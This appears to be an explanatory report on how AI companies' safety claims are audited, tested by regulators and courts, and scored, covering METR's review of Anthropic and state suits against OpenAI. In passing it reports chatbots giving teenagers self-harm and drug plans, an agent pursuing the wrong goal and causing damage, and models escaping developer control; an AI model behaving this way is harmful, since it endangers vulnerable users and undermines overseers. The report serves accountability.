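A random sample of 60 replies, all of them on time, would be just enough to support the 95% figure.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be reliable, meaning that different auditors who apply them to the same facts should reach similar conclusions. "Safe for teenagers" does not meet this requirement, so an auditor would have to ask the company for a narrower claim. The standard also allows an auditor to give either reasonable assurance, by stating that the claim is correct, or limited assurance, which takes less work, by stating only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong.

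SOC 2 has set criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and none of the five covers whether a chatbot's replies could hurt a child. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Management writes the assertion that the auditor checks, so it can leave out the company's weaknesses. A company with a poor age filter can ask for an opinion on its complaints desk alone, and the opinion will be correct. A parent who then sees "independently audited" on the product page can't tell what the audit left out, especially since SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a business reason to read them.

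### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to develop or run AI. A certification body checks that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so two certified companies could tolerate very different rates of dangerous replies.

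The certificate is still evidence about some components. The standard's listed controls include a way for people to report adverse impacts, so a certified company should have a reporting channel unless it has excluded that control. But the auditor doesn't send the assistant 300 crisis conversations. A certificate also normally lasts three years, with annual checks, while the model may change every few weeks.

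Companies often advertise the certificate as something broader. When Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, it used the words "for responsible AI" in the headline, but correctly described the certification in the text as covering the company's AI management system. The rules for certification bodies forbid companies from using the mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified. A more accurate line for the teenagers' assistant would be "An outside body has certified how we manage AI development. It did not test this assistant's replies."

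### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits for the most capable models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would verify the company's claims and also evaluate its practices against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The evaluation matters because verification alone would give companies a reason to make fewer claims. If a company has promised nothing about parental alerts, an auditor has no claim to refute, but an auditor who knows what other companies do can still report that the alerts are missing.

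An audit would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal and damages someone's property
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

Most of what a parent means by "safe" falls under the last of these, but a leak of a teenager's chats would fall under information security. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

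An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit supports and how much the audit relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table lists what must still be taken on trust at each level, and is partly inferred from their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
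| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers | Much of the information the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Fewer of the company's statements, though it could still hide something important |
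| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible | That the company isn't carrying out a skilled deception |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible | The auditor's own competence and judgement |

The obstacles to the top two levels are technical and organisational, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to remove them. Until then, "independently audited" can't mean that an audit would have caught a company determined to deceive its auditors. Buyers could at least recognise this limit from a label such as "AAL-1", provided they knew what the label meant.

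Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so each would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Suppose an auditor confirms that the assistant alerts linked parents within an hour. That finding might depend on a particular version of the crisis classifier and on at least two staff being on duty at night. If the company replaced the classifier in March, the finding would lapse that day, even if the new classifier was better. To catch such changes, the proposal combines periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the product and new reviews after releases or serious incidents. Cryptographic attestation could help show whether the audited model is still the one in use.

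### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace.

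Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

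Some of what METR published that autumn came under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Their review appeared five days after the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one in its announcement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this power and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers need each report to state its terms, as METR's reports do, because "METR has employee-like access" doesn't tell them who controlled the text.

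### The November assessment

Anthropic's August risk report included a claim that an outsider with access could test. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

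METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the wider question of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It included some fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

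Part of that judgement rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a comparison that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

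These figures don't show that the August sentence was false, because it was about the effect of AI assistance, whereas METR's estimate covers acceleration from all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI's contribution would take the rate from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The stronger criticism is that Anthropic gave the public a firm upper limit while privately thinking it might already have passed that limit. Without the private version, METR could have disputed the number but not shown that Anthropic had left out its own doubt.

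In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but couldn't describe. The redactions affect some components much more than others.

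| Component | What METR did | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-specified tasks are rising about twice as fast | Fitted a trend that included unreleased models | That Anthropic supplied correct and complete scores |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | Weighed interviews and internal data | METR's judgement, since part of the evidence is missing |
| No visible bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Examined possible bottlenecks | Nearly everything, since Anthropic redacted the analysis |
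| The public wording in August was less candid than the private wording | Compared the two versions | That METR described the private version fairly |
| Anthropic divides its computing power in a particular way between capabilities and safety | Planned a check that Anthropic dropped midway | Everything, since METR reached no conclusion |

METR also largely accepted Anthropic's records as accurate. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. The depth of access resembles AAL-2, but METR was answering one question about research speed, not auditing risks across the company, and it couldn't have ruled out deliberate deception. Nothing in its findings suggests that Anthropic falsified data.

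Others soon repeated the finding without its limits. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR considered the link between performance on those tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone worried about a race, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, and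 suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Either approach would let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could then form their own view and see which evaluators are competent. The November assessment partly fits this approach, since METR investigated its own question instead of checking Anthropic's statements one by one.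 But most readers can't check the evaluator's judgement against the evidence, which Cotra wanted them to be able to do.

### Who pays, and who chooses the scope

In most audits, the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid themselves systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, though it was usually higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how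 much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

METR relies mainly on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees, but it does use a significant amount of free computing credit from those companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donations can support at least one large evaluator. Donors seem unlikely to pay for routine audits of every developer.

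An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These ties don't seem to have stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it was too small and badly framed. Anthropic went on to give METR more access, though another company might have cut off contact.

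Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund that assigns the auditors, would come closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, but it would probably need a law.

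A company's control over the scope of its audit is harder to remove. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and adjust the scope when new problems appear, but an auditor can't examine records that a company refuses to produce. The auditor can at least report what it couldn't check, as METR did when it told readers that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power. Readers then have no reason to mistake a missing result for a good one. A standard contract could require every audit report to list the requests the company refused and the checks it ended early, with the company's reasons.

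## How regulators and courts handle bundled claims

An auditor checks claims that management has worded, but in a deception case a court decides what the company's words conveyed to the customers who saw them. A company that advertised a "safe" product therefore can't limit the case to its best safeguard.

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead.

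### How a deception case works

In a case about the claim "Our assistant is safe for teenagers," the FTC would first work out what consumers take the advertisement to mean. It considers the whole advertisement, including its pictures and what it implies, and sometimes surveys consumers. If reasonable people could take a claim in several ways and one of those meanings is false, the company is liable for that meaning, even if it misleads only a significant minority. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that "safe" referred only to sexual role-play if many parents thought it also covered self-harm.

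The next step is to separate factual claims from puffery, which is praise that nobody takes literally. "The friendliest chatbot in the world" is puffery, but "safe" can be either, depending on the words around it. When taxi companies sued Uber over phrases such as "the safest ride on the road", a federal judge in California let the case go ahead in 2015. Uber had also advertised background checks and strict standards, so a reasonable customer could conclude that its rides were measurably safer than taxis. By the same reasoning, "safe" at the top of a product page is more like a factual claim when the page also lists an age filter and parental alerts.

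The last step is to check substantiation, the evidence a company must hold before it makes a factual claim. A company that advertises that "tests show" something must have those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would consider reasonable. The FTC can win by showing that the company had no adequate basis for the claim, even if nobody knows whether it is true. This helps with AI because outsiders often can't test a claim, but a regulator can demand the company's records.

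In 1973, a US federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that Firestone's advertisements were deceptive in promising buyers a "safe tire" whatever they paid. The claim was too broad. In a survey, about 15% of tyre buyers took it to mean that every tyre was absolutely safe or free from defects, which Firestone couldn't guarantee, and the court indicated that 10% would have been enough to find deception. The same case covered a much more precise claim, that one of the tyres would "stop 25% quicker". That claim failed because the advertisement didn't mention the road surface, and Firestone's test results came only from wet, smooth concrete.

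### What "eco-friendly" has to mean

The FTC's Green Guides, which explain how deception law applies to environmental marketing, are the clearest official model for splitting a broad claim. In a survey for the 2012 edition, more than half of the respondents took unqualified claims such as "green" to mean that a product was recyclable, and 27% took them to mean that it did no environmental harm. A company can rarely substantiate all of these meanings, so the FTC advises against unqualified claims and recommends naming the specific benefit clearly and prominently.

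One example in the Guides is packaging described as "greener than our previous packaging" because it weighs 15% less. Without an explanation, the claim is deceptive because customers would expect other improvements too. The company can add that it cut the weight by 15%, but it also needs evidence that the lighter packaging is better for the environment overall. Similarly, an AI company that called its assistant "safer for teenagers" because it had blocked explicit role-play would need evidence that the assistant was safer for them overall. One part of a product can get worse while another improves. ChatGPT's hotline referrals, for example, got worse after the August launch.

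The Guides are not binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. The European Union has a stricter 2024 directive, which applies from 27 September 2026. Under it, a company may call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" only if it explains the claim clearly in the same place or can show recognised excellent environmental performance, for example through the EU Ecolabel. An authority doesn't have to show that the phrase misled anyone. The directive also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part.

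It has separate rules for promises. A company that advertises future environmental performance needs public, verifiable commitments and a detailed plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check its progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. OpenAI's undated promise to publish what it learns about teenagers would not meet these requirements.

Neither the US nor the EU has an equivalent rule for the word "safe" in AI marketing, though general laws against misleading advertising apply. The European exception would also be hard to copy because it relies on labels with agreed criteria for each type of product. Chatbots have no equivalent of the Ecolabel, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a poor substitute because it covers how a company is managed.

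### IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces

American authorities have already split several AI companies' claims into parts that can be checked separately. The FTC acted against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, and Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text. Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals.

| Company | Component | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged |
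|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Accuracy | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Its algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's tests |
| IntelliVision | Bias | No gender or racial bias | Error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth |
| IntelliVision | Training data | Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images |
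| IntelliVision | Spoofing | A photo or video can't fool the system | The company lacked adequate evidence |
| Workado | Accuracy | 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing |
| Pieces | Errors | A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate |

The four claims about IntelliVision needed different kinds of evidence. NIST's public tests were enough to challenge the claims about accuracy and bias, but the number of people in the training data came from the company's own records. Making the spoofing claim without evidence was itself a violation, so the FTC didn't have to show that a photograph could fool the system.

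Workado's case resembles Firestone's. Its detector was built for academic writing, but the company sold it for all kinds of text. The claim of 98% accuracy might have been defensible if it had been limited to academic writing. On general text, the detector's accuracy was 53%, which is barely better than guessing if half the samples are written by people.

Pieces claimed a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of thumb for clean results, supporting that claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and finding no severe errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate.

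All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the claims, and none paid a fine. The terms mostly concern what the companies may say in future:

- IntelliVision's order, final in January 2025, requires competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing. The company must record the dates, methods and results, and the number of images and people involved.
- Workado's order, final in August 2025, requires reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detector works. The company also had to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports for four years.
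- Pieces' agreement with Texas, from September 2024, lasts five years. If the company advertises a measure of its product's performance, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses and limitations.

These terms require several of the details that a checkable component needs, especially the property, the evidence and the conditions. A company that breaks them once the FTC order is final can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, while a first deceptive claim usually carries no fine.

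### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's complaint of 1 June 2026 is a much larger test. The state's law closely follows the FTC's approach, prohibiting statements and omissions likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as "trustworthy, reliable, and safe". That phrase is the state's summary of various advertisements, posts and remarks, most of which don't use those words. Because OpenAI didn't bundle these claims, Florida has to show that consumers understood them as a single claim. The table gives the main statements, the evidence against each and a judgement of how well the evidence matches the statement. The evidence consists of allegations that no court has yet tested.

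| Statement | Evidence against it | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use, severe diets and self-injury after brief warnings. A 16-year-old died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | Well for the ChatGPT of 2025, less well for later versions |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week when it needed months | Loosely, since a mission promises no particular amount of testing |
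| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | The same week of testing, and staff requests for more time that Altman, the chief executive, overruled | Strong evidence about one model, but the marketing statements Florida quotes don't promise this |
| Posts presenting ChatGPT as a help in managing healthcare | People who used AI tools were misdiagnosed as often as people who diagnosed themselves. A teenager died after ChatGPT said that two drugs were safe together | Fairly well, because the use is the same |
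| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Courts fined lawyers who relied on cases ChatGPT had invented | Poorly. The phrase may be puffery, and one of the fines dates from 2023, two years before GPT-5 |
| Advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business | AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events, and ChatGPT gave wrong tax advice | Poorly for farming, slightly better for business |
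| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | No evidence about data science | Hardly at all |

The claim about teenagers is the strongest part of the case. It concerns the product directly, parents would care about it, and researchers tested ChatGPT by posing as the users OpenAI said it protected. But the researchers published those tests in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida answers that the controls work only if a family links its accounts, and send alerts only in limited situations. OpenAI can also argue that a product can "help keep" teenagers safe without keeping all of them safe. A court will probably have to decide how parents understood the sentence as a whole.

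The data science claim is the most precise statement on the list, and Florida does the least to refute it. A reader could test it by giving the same tasks to people and to the agent. Florida quotes it as part of a general message that ChatGPT can do almost anything, then cites ChatGPT's errors in law, tax and news against that message. That would be enough if consumers took away that general message, but the errors don't show that the data science claim was false.

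Some of the evidence about teenagers is also useful for assessing chatbots in general, but it is weak evidence that one company lied about its own product. Florida cites research in which, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. The state writes that the research included ChatGPT, but the study's title refers to "AI therapy bots", and the complaint gives no separate figure for ChatGPT. A survey in which 13% of teenage users reported exposure to suicidal messages likewise covers AI chatbots in general. Another study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more.

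A company can break a precise promise without deceiving consumers in the legal sense. Florida's best example of a broken commitment plays only a small part in the case. According to the complaint, Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, and the team got 1–2%. This numerical promise would be fairly easy to check from company records, but the state doesn't include it in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

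The state also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT's interface has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes, so OpenAI will presumably argue that users knew this. Under the FTC's approach, a notice that people see after they have responded to an advertisement doesn't necessarily correct the advertisement.

Only two of the complaint's ten counts depend mainly on what OpenAI told the public. Others concern unfair practices, negligence and defective design. To prove unfairness, the state must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It doesn't have to establish what "safe" meant. These counts concern separate alleged faults in the product, such as inadequate age verification and features that encourage prolonged use. In private suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI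 has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts agreed, the state's defective design claims would be at risk, but its deception claims would survive because the consumer law also covers services.

The remedies Florida wants vary widely in precision. On data from children under 13, the complaint asks for an order with five conditions taken from federal privacy rules, including written notice and verifiable parental consent. On safety, it asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge granting the safety request would have to decide which statements about which risks OpenAI may not make.

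So far, the case has mostly dealt with procedure. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The state wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, and bar it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's "safety, reliability and accuracy" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Those three umbrella terms would cause the same difficulty for a judge. A separate criminal investigation concerns the Florida State shooting.

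### Eight more states and the FTC

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts, with claims that resemble Florida's. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Each state will have to identify what OpenAI told the public about testing, which is the weak point in Florida's version of that claim.

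Arkansas sued OpenAI under two state laws, one against deceptive trade practices and one on children's online privacy. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If 100,000 people saw one deceptive advertisement, the basic penalty could be $10,000 if the court counts the advertisement, or $1 billion if it counts each viewer.

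Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to stop building self-improving models until it can show that they will act in line with human values. The court could make the first condition checkable by specifying the safeguards and the tests. The second would be very hard to satisfy or enforce, because "human values" is even broader than "safe" and there is no agreed test for it.

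OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). "Industry-leading" is another bundled claim, because a company can lead on parental controls and lag on crisis referrals. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's more specific claims that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

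These figures are relevant to a claim that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but they are little help in judging whether it harms the most vulnerable. Suppose 5% of teenage users spend three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spend six minutes. The average would be 0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 6 = 14.7 minutes, so OpenAI's statement would be true despite the heavy users.

The date of the evidence is a better defence. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern incidents and findings from before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states respond that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's mixed results partly support them. The states can use evidence from 2025 to show that an assurance was false then and seek penalties for it, but they will need evidence about the current product to get an order changing it.

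The federal investigation is wider. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on 30 September the FTC confirmed an inquiry it had opened in the summer. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these would let investigators compare each public statement with the evidence the company held at the time. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

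A subpoena doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the FTC has not said which claims it doubts. The state cases and the suit California filed in November over OpenAI's internal safeguards are still at an early stage, and they may never produce a ruling on what "safe" means. In August, Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A settlement with OpenAI would probably also consist of specific measures, which would break the company's broad safety claim into separate commitments without anyone deciding whether the original claim was deceptive.

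### Laws that list duties

A legislature can avoid some of these arguments by listing what a company must do. The European Union and California have both done this, and the word "safe" has little legal importance in their lists.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks; control data quality; keep technical documents and logs; give instructions to the organisations that use the system; allow human oversight; achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Originally due on 2 August 2026; amendments move this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
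| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |

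High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark students' exams. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for them, but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use. A school buying an exam-marking system would then have a figure to compare and test. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an outside check may come only after something goes wrong.

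An ordinary chatbot for teenagers would probably not be high-risk under these rules. A feature that graded homework to decide which class a pupil joined might be, but the crisis conversations that most worry parents would not be on the list. Listing duties in law therefore has the same completeness problem, because it makes a claim easier to check only for the products and harms that legislators thought to include.

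The EU's Code of Practice fills in the details for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own thresholds but must define them in measurable terms and justify them. This is a sensible compromise while nobody knows the right thresholds, though a company could still justify a lenient one.

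SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, secure their models and respond to incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it complies with its framework. This ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

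SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. If an assistant encouraged many teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, the law's rule about false statements would not apply to a claim that the assistant was safe for teenagers. Parents and states would have to challenge that claim under ordinary deception law.

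Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 appears to have led to a fine so far. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of OpenAI's framework was an early test of SB 53. The law's maximum fine of $1 million may also limit its effect. Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million a year, so the fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which is at least 15 times as high.

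### Whether precise claims attract more lawsuits

A company's lawyers might conclude from these cases that publishing a number is riskier than making a vague assurance. The FTC needed one independent test to challenge Workado's claim of 98% accuracy, while Florida has written an 83-page complaint about "trustworthy, reliable, and safe" and still has to prove what the phrase conveyed. Vague words can also count as puffery, which generally isn't legally deceptive.

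The settlements may add to this pressure. Pieces has to explain or substantiate a performance figure only if it advertises one. It could avoid this by deleting the figure and calling its software "highly accurate", although its agreement also forbids misleading claims in general. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is harder to violate than a promise to test every three months. This may partly explain the looser wording in some companies' pause pledges, although Anthropic gave competition as its reason.

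Environmental marketing offers some evidence that companies react to scrutiny by saying less. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and found that about a quarter didn't plan to publicise their science-based climate targets. The survey doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the cause. If AI companies said less about safety, parents would see fewer misleading promises, but they would also lose figures they could have compared.

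Vagueness isn't a reliable defence. Firestone lost on "safe tire" because the phrase was broad enough to imply a guarantee the company couldn't make, and the FTC's Green Guides discourage "eco-friendly" for the same reason. If the FTC published similar guidance on AI, a company that used the word "safe" without qualification would know that it might have to substantiate every meaning reasonable parents gave it. Companies would then have a reason to limit a claim to one version, one test and one date, because that claim would need less evidence.

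Legislators could also protect companies that make precise claims honestly, as SB 53's exception for good-faith statements does for catastrophic risk. A wider exception might protect a company that published its method, ran the test as described and promptly corrected the figure when a better test contradicted it. Workado would probably not have qualified, since it advertised a figure for all text although its tool was built for academic writing. Companies could abuse the exception by publishing careful numbers about trivial matters, so it should cover only the stated figure.

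## How commitment trackers score bundled pledges

Lawsuits deal with one company at a time and can take years. Researchers and advocacy groups work faster by scoring many companies' promises against what the companies have published. These commitment trackers can't demand records or impose fines, so their scores depend heavily on how they treat missing evidence.

### Eight commitments and thirty indicators

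In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the White House text. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using public evidence up to the end of 2024.

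| Commitment | Indicators | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Share information about risks | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Eight companies scored zero |
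| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |

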